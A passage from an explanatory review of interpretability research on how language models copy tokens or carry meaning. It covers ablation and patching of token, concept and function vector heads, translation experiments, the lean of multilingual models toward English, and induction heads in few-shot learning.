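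The word "probably" is needed because a ranked list can miss heads that matter. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. Freezing the outputs of the five heads that behave most clearly as induction heads removed 60.8% of the model's benefit from copying earlier text. Freezing a group of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while freezing random groups of thirty typically removed about 2%. Freezing any one of the other twenty-five heads alone had almost no effect. If the larger models contain similar backup heads, some token copying may survive the ablation. It could be too weak for nonsense but still help with English words, where the model has other clues about which token comes next.

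Capitalisation also leaves the choice of route open, though less obviously. A model could turn "recover" into "RECOVER" by applying a rule about strings, or by carrying over the word's meaning and expressing it in capitals. Llama-2-7b can still do the task under both ablations. Llama-3-8b seems to use a blend of the two kinds of head, so the balance for the same task can differ between models.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

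The vocabulary lists measure one token per prompt. To see what a model writes when it loses token heads, Feucht and colleagues gave it a long sentence twice and let it generate a third copy. The intact Llama-2-7b reproduced the sentence exactly. With 32 token heads removed, it produced a sentence with much the same content but different wording:

| Original | With 32 token heads removed |
|---|---|
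| "not without pleasure" | (missing) |
| "my comments to his lines" | "my comments on his lines" |
| "in many cases" | "many times" |
| "my poet's fiery orb" | "his fiery orb" |

The model also moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end of the sentence but kept the phrase word for word, so the ablation did not turn every expression into a synonym. Concept heads may have carried the meaning of "opalescent", which that same word expresses most naturally, or some token copying may have remained after the ablation.

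Something similar happened with a short piece of Python code that used a loop to collect the items at even positions in a list. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line version that gives the same result, the only equivalent rewrite from the four models. Llama-2-7b also wrote a one-line version, but its code treated the list as a list of lists.

The paraphrases of the sentence were not always faithful either. In OLMo-2-7b's version, the speaker rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b added that the speaker found the comments true and agreed with them, which is not in the original. Pythia copied nearly the whole sentence when Feucht and colleagues removed only 16 of its token heads and supplied more of the opening.

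They chose 32 because removing many more heads stopped the models from copying at all. They present these outputs as examples and don't measure how often paraphrasing occurs. Still, the examples are hard to explain if token heads are the only means of copying, because a model with no other source of information about the sentence should have lost the sentence's content as well as its wording.

Free generation also revealed a loss that didn't show up in the accuracy scores. In the scored English task, the prompt already contains nine of the ten repeated words and the number 10, so the model only has to add the last word. When models without their top 32 token heads had to write out the second list from the start, Llama-3-8b copied the words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used the words, beginning with one about a long stay in hospital. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b produced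 none of the words and generated lines such as "English to French" instead. High accuracy on the tenth word therefore doesn't mean that a model can still copy the list. The token heads may also help the model recognise that the list is repeating, or keep its place.

### Where the separation weakens

Some heads contribute to both routes. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score, but in the "windowpane" example it also attended to "ane", the end of the word. Concept head 13.23 puts noticeable attention on the next token in random strings. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever unit comes next, whether a token or a word. Every model had a few heads in the top 64 of both rankings. Ablating these heads removes part of both routes, so no ranking can attribute their effect to one route alone.

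Feucht and colleagues also repeated the ablations in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed number of tokens. Removing concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token French words than to that of longer ones, and the two kinds of head were easier to separate on words of two or three tokens. The attention patterns would lead us to expect this, because in a single-token word both kinds of head attend to the same position, which contains both the token's identity and the word's meaning. A token head that attends there may copy some of the meaning as well. Many common English words are single tokens, so results from long words may overstate how separate the routes are in everyday text.

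Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b broadly followed the pattern of Llama-2-7b, although removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also reduced its accuracy on nonsense. Pythia-6.9b was the clearest exception. Removing its token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying, while English copying and capitalisation stayed fairly accurate. Removing its concept heads still did much more damage to tasks that depend on meaning than to other tasks, so only half of the double dissociation holds for this model.

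Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia-6.9b was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in it. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data and design. Comparing ablations at several stages of one model's training would be a better test.

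### Recovering a name without its exact tokens

If exact copying and meaning depend on different computations, researchers should be able to disturb one without the other using methods other than removing ranked heads. He, Liu and colleagues did this in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base (*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, 2026). They inserted each of 100 famous names into five prompts. In one prompt, the speaker says that Orwell is their friend and asks for the friend's name. In another, the model is told that exactly one of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute is a person's name and is asked which it is.

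The researchers then blocked all other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, except the final one, from which the model predicts its answer. They set these attention weights to zero after the head had calculated them, so the weights on other tokens stayed the same. A head that simply copied the name's token should have been unaffected, because the final token could still attend to the name directly.

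Instead, almost half of the answers referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". The model had kept enough information to identify the person but had lost the exact form of the name. This is useful support for the two-route picture because the model and the intervention are both new. However, it covers only one direction, since none of the experiments preserved the exact name while removing the information about who it referred to.

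The evidence for a loss of exact form is also more mixed than "George" suggests. Another answer in the same category was "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", which contains the original surname. And if "George" often appeared next to "Orwell" in the training text, a model could produce one from the other by associating the strings. Translation is therefore a stronger test of meaning, although a model could also translate some words using stored pairs.

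He and colleagues also show that exact copying can require more than a head at the final position attending to a token and writing it out. It can fail unless other tokens in the prompt have also attended to the name. These prompts don't contain the repeated string that a token induction head would normally match, so the final position needs another way to determine where to look and what to take. The ablations in the vocabulary-list experiments removed heads at every position, so some of the damage may have come from losing what those heads do earlier in the prompt, and not only what they copy at the end.

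The block caused more serious errors in two of the prompts, including the one about apple, mouse and flute. The model often gave a wrong name or no name, answering "Mouse" in one case instead of "Nobel". Attention from the final position to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its original strength, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again. Allowing the other tokens to attend to the name in just two layers also made many more answers exact, and layers 5 and 6 worked best overall.

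The other tokens mostly did not hold a copy of the name. When the researchers instead blocked the final position from attending to the name, almost every answer was wrong, even though the other tokens could now attend to it. The model recovered more names when a fitting description followed the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". A wrong profession did not help, and neither did "a human", which is true but too general. Since "a physicist" also describes Newton, the model could not have worked out the name from the description alone.

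He and colleagues also located the layers that retrieve the name, by letting the model access it only within a window of eight to twelve consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced a correct answer. In the second half, retrieval worked best in one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end, and was weaker around layer 24. The experiment cannot show whether either group specialises in exact tokens or in meaning, because the researchers counted "George" and "Orwell" as equally correct. They also did not test individual token or concept heads, so their results don't show whether the heads that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama have counterparts in these layers of Qwen.

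## Translating a word: moving meaning from one prompt to another

The Spanish word for "child", "niño", and the Chinese word, "孩子", have no tokens in common, so a head that copies tokens from Spanish text can't produce the Chinese word. But a correct translation could still come from a stored pair of strings, and the drop in accuracy after researchers remove concept heads doesn't rule this out. A more direct test is to take those heads' outputs from one prompt, insert them into another prompt that uses different languages, and see what the model writes.

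### One patch, step by step

Feucht and colleagues used prompts that give five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. In one example, the source prompt is Spanish to Italian and ends with "niño". The receiving prompt is Japanese to Chinese and ends with a different word, such as the Japanese for "boat".

The experimenter first runs the model on the source prompt and saves the outputs of the highest-ranked concept heads at the last token, where the model is about to write the Italian word. The experimenter then runs the model on the receiving prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads at that prompt's last token with the saved ones. Since a word can take several tokens, Feucht and colleagues let the model generate ten tokens and repeated the replacement at each new one.

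The answer depends on what the patched heads carry:

| Answer | What the patched heads would have carried |
|---|---|
| "boat" in Chinese (船) | Nothing that determines the answer |
| "boat" in Italian (barca) | The output language only |
| "child" in Italian (bambino) | The word and the output language |
| "niño" | The Spanish string |
| "child" in Chinese (孩子) | The word, but not the output language |

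In one example, the model wrote "孩子" ("child"). With 80 heads patched, Llama-2-7b gave the source prompt's word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, according to Feucht. That is close to the model's ordinary accuracy at translating Japanese to Chinese, so the patch could hardly have worked much better.

Patching many fewer or many more than 80 heads was less effective. With fewer, the remaining concept heads probably still carry "boat". With more, the patch includes heads that do other things, which may disturb the Japanese-to-Chinese task. Ablation also best separated translation from nonsense copying at roughly 80 heads. Both experiments therefore suggest a similar number of heads matter, but they use the same ranking of heads, so they are not independent evidence that these are the right ones.

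Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other combinations of languages. The effect was weakest when they patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one.

### Changing the language and keeping the word

The same procedure works with function vector heads, which carry information about the task shown in the examples. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from French-to-English prompts into German-to-Russian prompts, Llama-2-7b tended to translate the German word correctly, but into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads, by contrast, changes the word but keeps the output language.

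Ablation could not have shown this, because removing either set of heads lowers translation accuracy in much the same way. Patching replaces information instead of removing it, and the model's new answer shows what the new information was. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain that answer, which is the correct Chinese word for something the prompt never mentions.

The separation is cleaner in some languages than in others. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt did not switch the output to Italian. Patching these heads worked best for the French and German combination, where patching concept heads worked worst. One possible reason is that the two sets overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models is also the top function vector head. Patching it from a French-to-English prompt may lead the model to write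 the right word in English instead of the target language.

Another possible reason is that English is the model's default. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied the translation of whole sentences between English and ten other languages. They corrupted the examples in a prompt in two ways. They put the example translations into assorted languages to remove the information about which language to write. They also replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language to remove the information that the output should keep the input's meaning. By patching from clean prompts, they then identified one set of heads for each kind of information, with little overlap between the sets.

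When Lasnier and colleagues removed the 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B most important for the output language, the model could no longer keep to the right language when translating out of English. When translating into English, it still wrote English whichever set of heads they removed. Feucht and colleagues' patch may therefore have produced English partly by removing the instruction to write Russian, without supplying an instruction to write English. That would also explain why Italian did not appear in the other experiment. Removing the same heads from the German-to-Russian prompt, without patching anything in, would test this. The explanation may be incomplete, because Gemma mixed several languages after the ablation instead of simply switching to English.

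The heads that Lasnier and colleagues link to meaning differ from concept heads, which carry specific meanings. The team averaged the outputs of these meaning-linked heads over many prompts, which removes the meaning of any particular sentence. When they added these averages and those from the language heads to the residual stream, the model translated new sentences without instructions or examples. The averages from the meaning-linked heads must therefore carry something like the instruction "keep the meaning". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that the work on translation heads concerns whether a model translates and into which language, not specific semantic content.

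### Testing whether a meaning is tied to its language

The "niño" experiment doesn't rule out that the patched heads carry a representation specific to the Spanish word, which later layers convert to Chinese using a stored link between the two languages. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues had already designed a test for this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), and Feucht and colleagues later adapted their experiments.

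They set out two hypotheses. If concept and language are independent, the vector for concept C in language ℓ could be a sum:

z(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ)

The model could then change the concept without changing the language, or the reverse, and would need only one procedure per output language to turn z(C) into a word. If concept and language are entangled, the model needs a separate procedure for each pair of input and output languages.

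Their first experiment located where each kind of information arrives. The source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the receiving prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the entire residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, in the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b. Across 200 pairs of prompts like these, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

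| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the early layers, the vector at the last token contains neither the word nor the output language, so replacing it makes no difference. By layer 12 it specifies Italian but not yet "book", and the model still gets "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. A few layers later it contains both. The middle stage was less distinct in Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more. The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

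This experiment never produced "book" in Chinese, because by the time the vector at the prompt's last token contained "book", it also specified Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore patched at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to "book" in Chinese. When they started later, the vector at the prompt's last token already contained "lemon".

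Either hypothesis could still explain that result, so the decisive experiment used an average. Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for "book" from five prompts, in which the word appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched in their mean. If the sum above is right, the mean is:

mean = z(C) + average of the five z(ℓ)

If concept and language are separate, the mean preserves the concept and mixes only the language part. If they are entangled, the mean blends five different things, and a procedure for translating from German or Spanish should have trouble with it. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up.

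Averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come merely from smoothing out the effects of the examples. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging across languages works like a vote, because a word may express the intended concept less clearly in one language and the others can make up for it.

The five words in this test included the Chinese one, which is the answer, so some of the gain may have come from that word's own tokens. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues patched averaged vectors into a prompt that asks for a definition. The model wrote definitions in English even though none of the source words were English, and these were at least as similar to dictionary definitions as the ones it wrote when prompted normally. Stored pairs of words seem unlikely to explain this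 result, because a definition is not a translation of a single string.

The gain from averaging also appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B, so it is not limited to small models. But Dumas and colleagues tested translation with simple words for things that can be pictured, and did not test words that lack a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

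The two sets of experiments support each other. Dumas and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream, which shows that it contains a transferable meaning. Feucht and colleagues replaced only some heads' outputs, which shows how that meaning reaches the position where the model writes its answer. They did not average the heads' outputs across languages, so the claim that these heads carry language-independent meaning depends on both results.

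### Concept and token subspaces

If a word's vector is a sum of parts, we should be able to separate the part that represents meaning. The concept lens, which made word analogies more accurate in the experiments described earlier, is meant to do this.

To test an analogy such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, Feucht and colleagues put each word at the end of a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the vector at the word's last token. They multiplied each vector by the lens L and calculated:

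L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

The analogy counted as correct if L(Beijing) was closer to the result than any other word in the task. For capital cities, this arithmetic was as accurate as Llama-2-7b given five examples. A lens built from all the model's heads did worse on every task except turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The improvement therefore depends on choosing the right heads, not just on passing the vectors through attention weights.

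Some failures are weak evidence about how the model represents meaning. If v is the step from "possible" to "impossible", the step back is −v. Since each word is the opposite of the other, the arithmetic requires both steps to be the same, and v = −v only if v is zero. No useful vector can therefore produce antonyms in both directions, even though the same model can produce them in the vocabulary lists and needs its concept heads to do so.

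These analogies test relations between English words. They show that concept heads read a part of the residual stream where meanings are arranged regularly, but they don't show that the arrangement is the same in other languages.

### The lean toward English

A representation can be separable from the prompt's language and still be closer to one language than to others. This matters for distinguishing the routes because, if the model turned "fleur" into the string "flower" and then looked up the Chinese for "flower", translation might require only two lookups of stored strings and no representation of meaning.

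Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found a pattern that looks like this. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vector to logits at an earlier layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Their prompts asked Llama-2 models to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B, the results fell into three phases:

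- **Layers 1–40:** the predictions are close to random.
- **Layers 41–70:** the English word, "flower", is more likely than the Chinese one.
- **Layers 71–80:** the Chinese word, "花", takes over.

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training data and Chinese only 0.13%, so a lean toward English is unsurprising. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that the English word for a concept lies closer to it than the Chinese word does. They don't conclude that the model translates into English first. In these layers, most of the vector points in directions that have little effect on the logits, so the logit lens misses most of what the vector contains. Dumas and colleagues' experiments, which grew out of this work, support the proposal by showing that the model can use a concept averaged over several languages.

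Wendler and colleagues also asked the models to repeat a word in the same language, which requires only exact copying. In most languages, the English equivalent still appeared in the middle layers, though it was not in the prompt. This suggests that the semantic route is active even when copying would be enough. The English equivalent was less prominent than in translation, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word or faster. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this explains why Chinese differed, which would mean that the surface route contributes earlier when a word is a single token. However, the logit lens only reads the model's state, so it can't show whether the English-like representation affected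 the repeated word.

How much English researchers find also depends on their method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three methods on models of seven to nine billion parameters, using questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens indicated much more English than a method that compares a vector with the typical vectors for each language, and more than the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. But the tuned lens may understate English, because it is trained to predict the final output and can hide a real detour through English. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which method is closest to the truth. Results also differ between models when the method is the same. On translations between other languages, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2-7b, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B, and weaker still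 in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

Interventions offer evidence that doesn't depend on reading words out of the middle layers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied four larger open models, from Gemma-2-27B to Mixtral-8x22B. They used sentences in five languages to make vectors that push a model to write about a topic such as animals. When the model was writing in a language other than English, the English vectors generally worked better than the others, including those derived from the language it was writing in. If meaning were fully neutral between languages, the source language should have made little difference. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose topic-related words in a space close to English. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that English sentences give a cleaner version of a shared concept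 because the models know English best.

Their logit lens results suggest that how often a model passes through English depends on the type of word as well as the model. When generating Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B passed through the English equivalent for 71% of words, and the more multilingual Aya-23-35B did so for 41%. Models often passed through English for nouns and verbs, but Aya and Llama-3.1-70B rarely did for mainly grammatical words, such as prepositions and articles. One sentence can therefore contain some words that a model seems to choose by meaning in an English-like form and others that it produces directly in the output language.

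Other languages can also affect how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. In all 32 comparisons, the second language changed the relative positions of English concepts more than a different random starting point for training did. So a shared representation can reflect every language in the training data, though English is the most prominent in models trained mainly on English.

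Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of this circuitry across languages, so sharing seems to increase with model size. If that trend holds, the semantic route in large models may depend less on the language of the prompt than the experiments on seven-billion-parameter models suggest.

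## Few-shot examples: copying labels or inferring the task

The translation prompts above are few-shot prompts, which give a model a few worked examples to continue from. Researchers call the ability to perform a task this way in-context learning, because the model's weights stay the same. In many few-shot tasks, unlike translation, the answer is a label that already appears in the examples, and researchers disagree about how much models rely on copying in these tasks.

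### Three ways to reach the same label

Suppose a prompt labels the review "a warm and funny film" as positive and "two hours of tedium" as negative. It then gives a new review, "a delight from start to finish", followed by "Label:". At least three kinds of computation could lead the model to predict "positive".

The model could copy an earlier label. A token induction head at the final "Label:" would find two earlier occurrences and could copy the word after either one. Both match equally well, but a head that also compared the reviews could attend to the label of the more similar review. The model could instead infer from the examples that the task is to judge sentiment, then apply that task to the new review. It could also rely on the usual meaning of the labels, since "positive" fits "delight" whatever the examples show.

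Changing the labels in the examples separates some of these possibilities:

| Labels in the examples | Prediction from the usual meaning | Prediction from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | "positive" |
| Flipped | "positive" | "negative" |
| "Foo" for praise, "Bar" for criticism | None | "Foo" |
| Random | "positive" | None |

These possibilities don't correspond exactly to the surface and semantic routes. A model that copies the label of the most similar review is copying a token, but it has to use the meaning of the reviews to choose which one.

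### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed the standard method for finding function vector heads. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they run the model on many prompts, each with ten correct examples like "hot: cold", and average each head's output at the last token. Because the prompts contain different words, the average mostly keeps what the prompts share, which is the task.

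They then shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might come before "small" and "big" before "cold". The format and vocabulary stay the same, but the examples no longer show a consistent relation. Finally, they replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from the correct prompts:

function vector score of h = average over tasks and prompts of [P(correct answer with h patched) − P(correct answer in the shuffled run)]

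In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. For each task, they added these heads' average outputs together to make a single vector, the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network had a large effect on six test tasks:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
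|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only words that the model handled correctly after ten good examples, so these figures show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. That prompt has no earlier answers to copy. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers further computation and doesn't contain the answer.

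Function vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, so the two are easy to confuse from attention patterns alone. However, some function vector heads don't show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens and, separately, by its function vector score. They mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking, then tested the models with ten examples per prompt on 19 tasks that were not used to compute the function vector scores.

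Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. Some of the drop from removing induction heads could have come from heads that do both jobs. The top 2% of heads in the two rankings did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But in most models the top function vector heads also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% of induction heads could also remove many important function vector heads.

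Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this with exclusion ablation. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one in the ranking. When they removed function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt performance about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop.

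The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. However, function vector scores did not rise steadily with size.

This is strong evidence that these tasks depend little on heads that only match repeated tokens. It is weaker evidence about heads that are also function vector heads, because both experiments leave the top-ranked ones in place and don't measure their contribution. The comparison may also favour function vector heads, since their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention. Heads can match repeated tokens without copying, so some of the heads ranked highest for induction may copy little.

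### Patterns that depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had found much larger effects in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Their prompts labelled sequences with a particular pattern "Foo" and sequences without it "Bar". They removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by mean ablation, and compared the results with removing random heads from the same layers. In Llama-3-8B, with ten examples, accuracy changed as follows:

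| Pattern | Example | Intact model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X H X H | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% |
| Recursion | V D D D | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% |
| Centre-embedding | X B V B X | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% |
| Fruit, then animal | grape shark | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% |

Removing 1% of the heads lowered performance by up to 31.6 percentage points, and removing 3% brought performance on the letter patterns close to chance, which is about 50%. The losses in InternLM2-20B were smaller but followed a similar pattern.

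Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they were removed. The heads' importance therefore seems to come largely from this attention pattern.

Exact matching could not have solved these tasks. "X H X H" and "Q A Q A" share no letters, so the model must recognise the pattern before it can choose the right label. For "grape shark", it also needs to know that a grape is a fruit and a shark is an animal. The researchers excluded examples that repeated one of the query's words in the same role, such as "mango monkey" before "mango shark". Olsson and colleagues had seen an induction head attend to abstract patterns like these, and the ablations show that such heads can also affect the answer.

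### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks explain part of the difference. In the Foo and Bar prompts, the answer is always a label from the examples, but in many of the tasks that Todd and colleagues collected and Yin and Steinhardt reused, such as translating a word, the answer usually doesn't appear in the examples. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* supports this explanation. Removing induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B made it worse at recognising sequences that contained a pattern, but had mixed effects on sequences without one.

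Overlap between the two kinds of head may explain another part. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads, so some of the heads they removed may have carried task information. Yin and Steinhardt's control makes this plausible, but they did not apply it to the same patterns in Llama-3-8B. Repeating the Foo and Bar experiment without removing function vector heads would be the most direct way to settle this.

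The choice of metric explains less here, because both studies measured accuracy. But Crosbie and Shutova made the task easier by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model didn't have to work out what kind of answer to give. They also tested classification of real text and measured how much of the benefit from ten examples was lost when they removed heads. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing 1% of its induction heads eliminated 63.8% of that benefit, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

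The metric matters more for the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues. They concluded that induction heads might drive most in-context learning, but they did not measure few-shot accuracy.

### Falling loss is not few-shot accuracy

Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Yin and Steinhardt call the result the token-loss difference and write it so that higher is better:

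token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, but removing function vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. By token 500, an ordinary document has usually repeated some names and phrases, and copying makes these repetitions easier to predict. Few-shot accuracy instead depends on a single answer after a set of examples.

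Few-shot performance and the token-loss difference can move in opposite directions. Suppose the loss falls during training from 3.2 to 2.6 at token 50, and from 2.7 to 2.3 at token 500. The model has improved at both positions, but the token-loss difference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models based on a three-billion-parameter design and found that few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference declined. The difference declined because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

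One of these models was a standard 36-layer network. The "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers during training. The "looped" model applied a block of eight layers twice in each run. Kapl and colleagues repeated the exclusion ablations on all three models and measured the effect at each position, using the same text.

Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads in every model, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function vector heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. Losing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but in the standard model losing function vector heads did more harm throughout the 4,096-token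 text.

The growth probably occurs because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from. So the balance between the two kinds of head can depend on where in a text we measure it, as well as on the task. The differences between the three models are less certain, because Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once.

### What the task heads represent

A drop in accuracy after removing function vector heads doesn't prove that a prediction used the semantic route, because the task may have nothing to do with meaning. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. In ABA the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third sequence correctly 95% of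 the time.

To find heads that carry the rule, they patched between prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. In a simplified example, an ABA prompt ends in "pen cup" and an ABB prompt ends in "cup pen", so the answer to both is "pen". If a head carries the token "pen", patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should leave the answer unchanged. If the head carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should change to "cup".

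Yang and colleagues found heads in the middle layers whose outputs pushed the answer toward "cup", and called them symbolic induction heads. "Retrieval heads" in later layers then find the token that fits the rule and copy it. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, but at 0.82 with function vector scores. The symbolic heads still carried some information about the particular tokens, so they did not perfectly separate the rule from the tokens.

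A high correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of head do the same job. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B by adding function vectors to prompts without examples and then removing other heads:

| Condition | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Added, with symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
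| Added, with retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The function vector could replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. It could not replace the retrieval heads, which the model needs to turn the rule into a token. So the model's final step in this task is still to copy a token, even though an abstract rule determines which one.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related mechanism for arithmetic, using prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Several heads each contributed part of the add-one function, and together they resembled an induction circuit that passes on a function instead of a token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also found function vector heads in models trained with copying suppressed, so these heads don't depend on ordinary training that rewards copying.

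The task representation in some heads is easy to read. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the outputs of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into words. Some heads produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and "opposite" when it was to give an antonym. On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same whether the prompt described the task or showed examples. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical task heads or the strength of their outputs. Adding examples tended to increase both.

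The same experiments show how a model can infer the wrong task. One prompt pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6", a missile, with "North Korea". The model then has to answer for "Bluesmobile", a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer is the car's maker, Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like the missile strengthened the heads for naming a product's country and weakened those for naming its producer.

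Lexical task heads differ from function vector heads, and patching them restored 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson likewise found that the heads that represent a concept most consistently across prompt formats differ from the heads that drive few-shot answers.

### When labels contradict their meaning

Early experiments suggested that models hardly used the pairing between examples and labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and replaced the examples' labels with random ones from the same label set. Across six models of up to 175 billion parameters, performance usually fell by no more than five percentage points. Using random English words as labels lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted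 labels in the usual way. The examples helped partly by showing which labels were available, and the models could do much of the rest of the task by relying on the labels' usual meanings.

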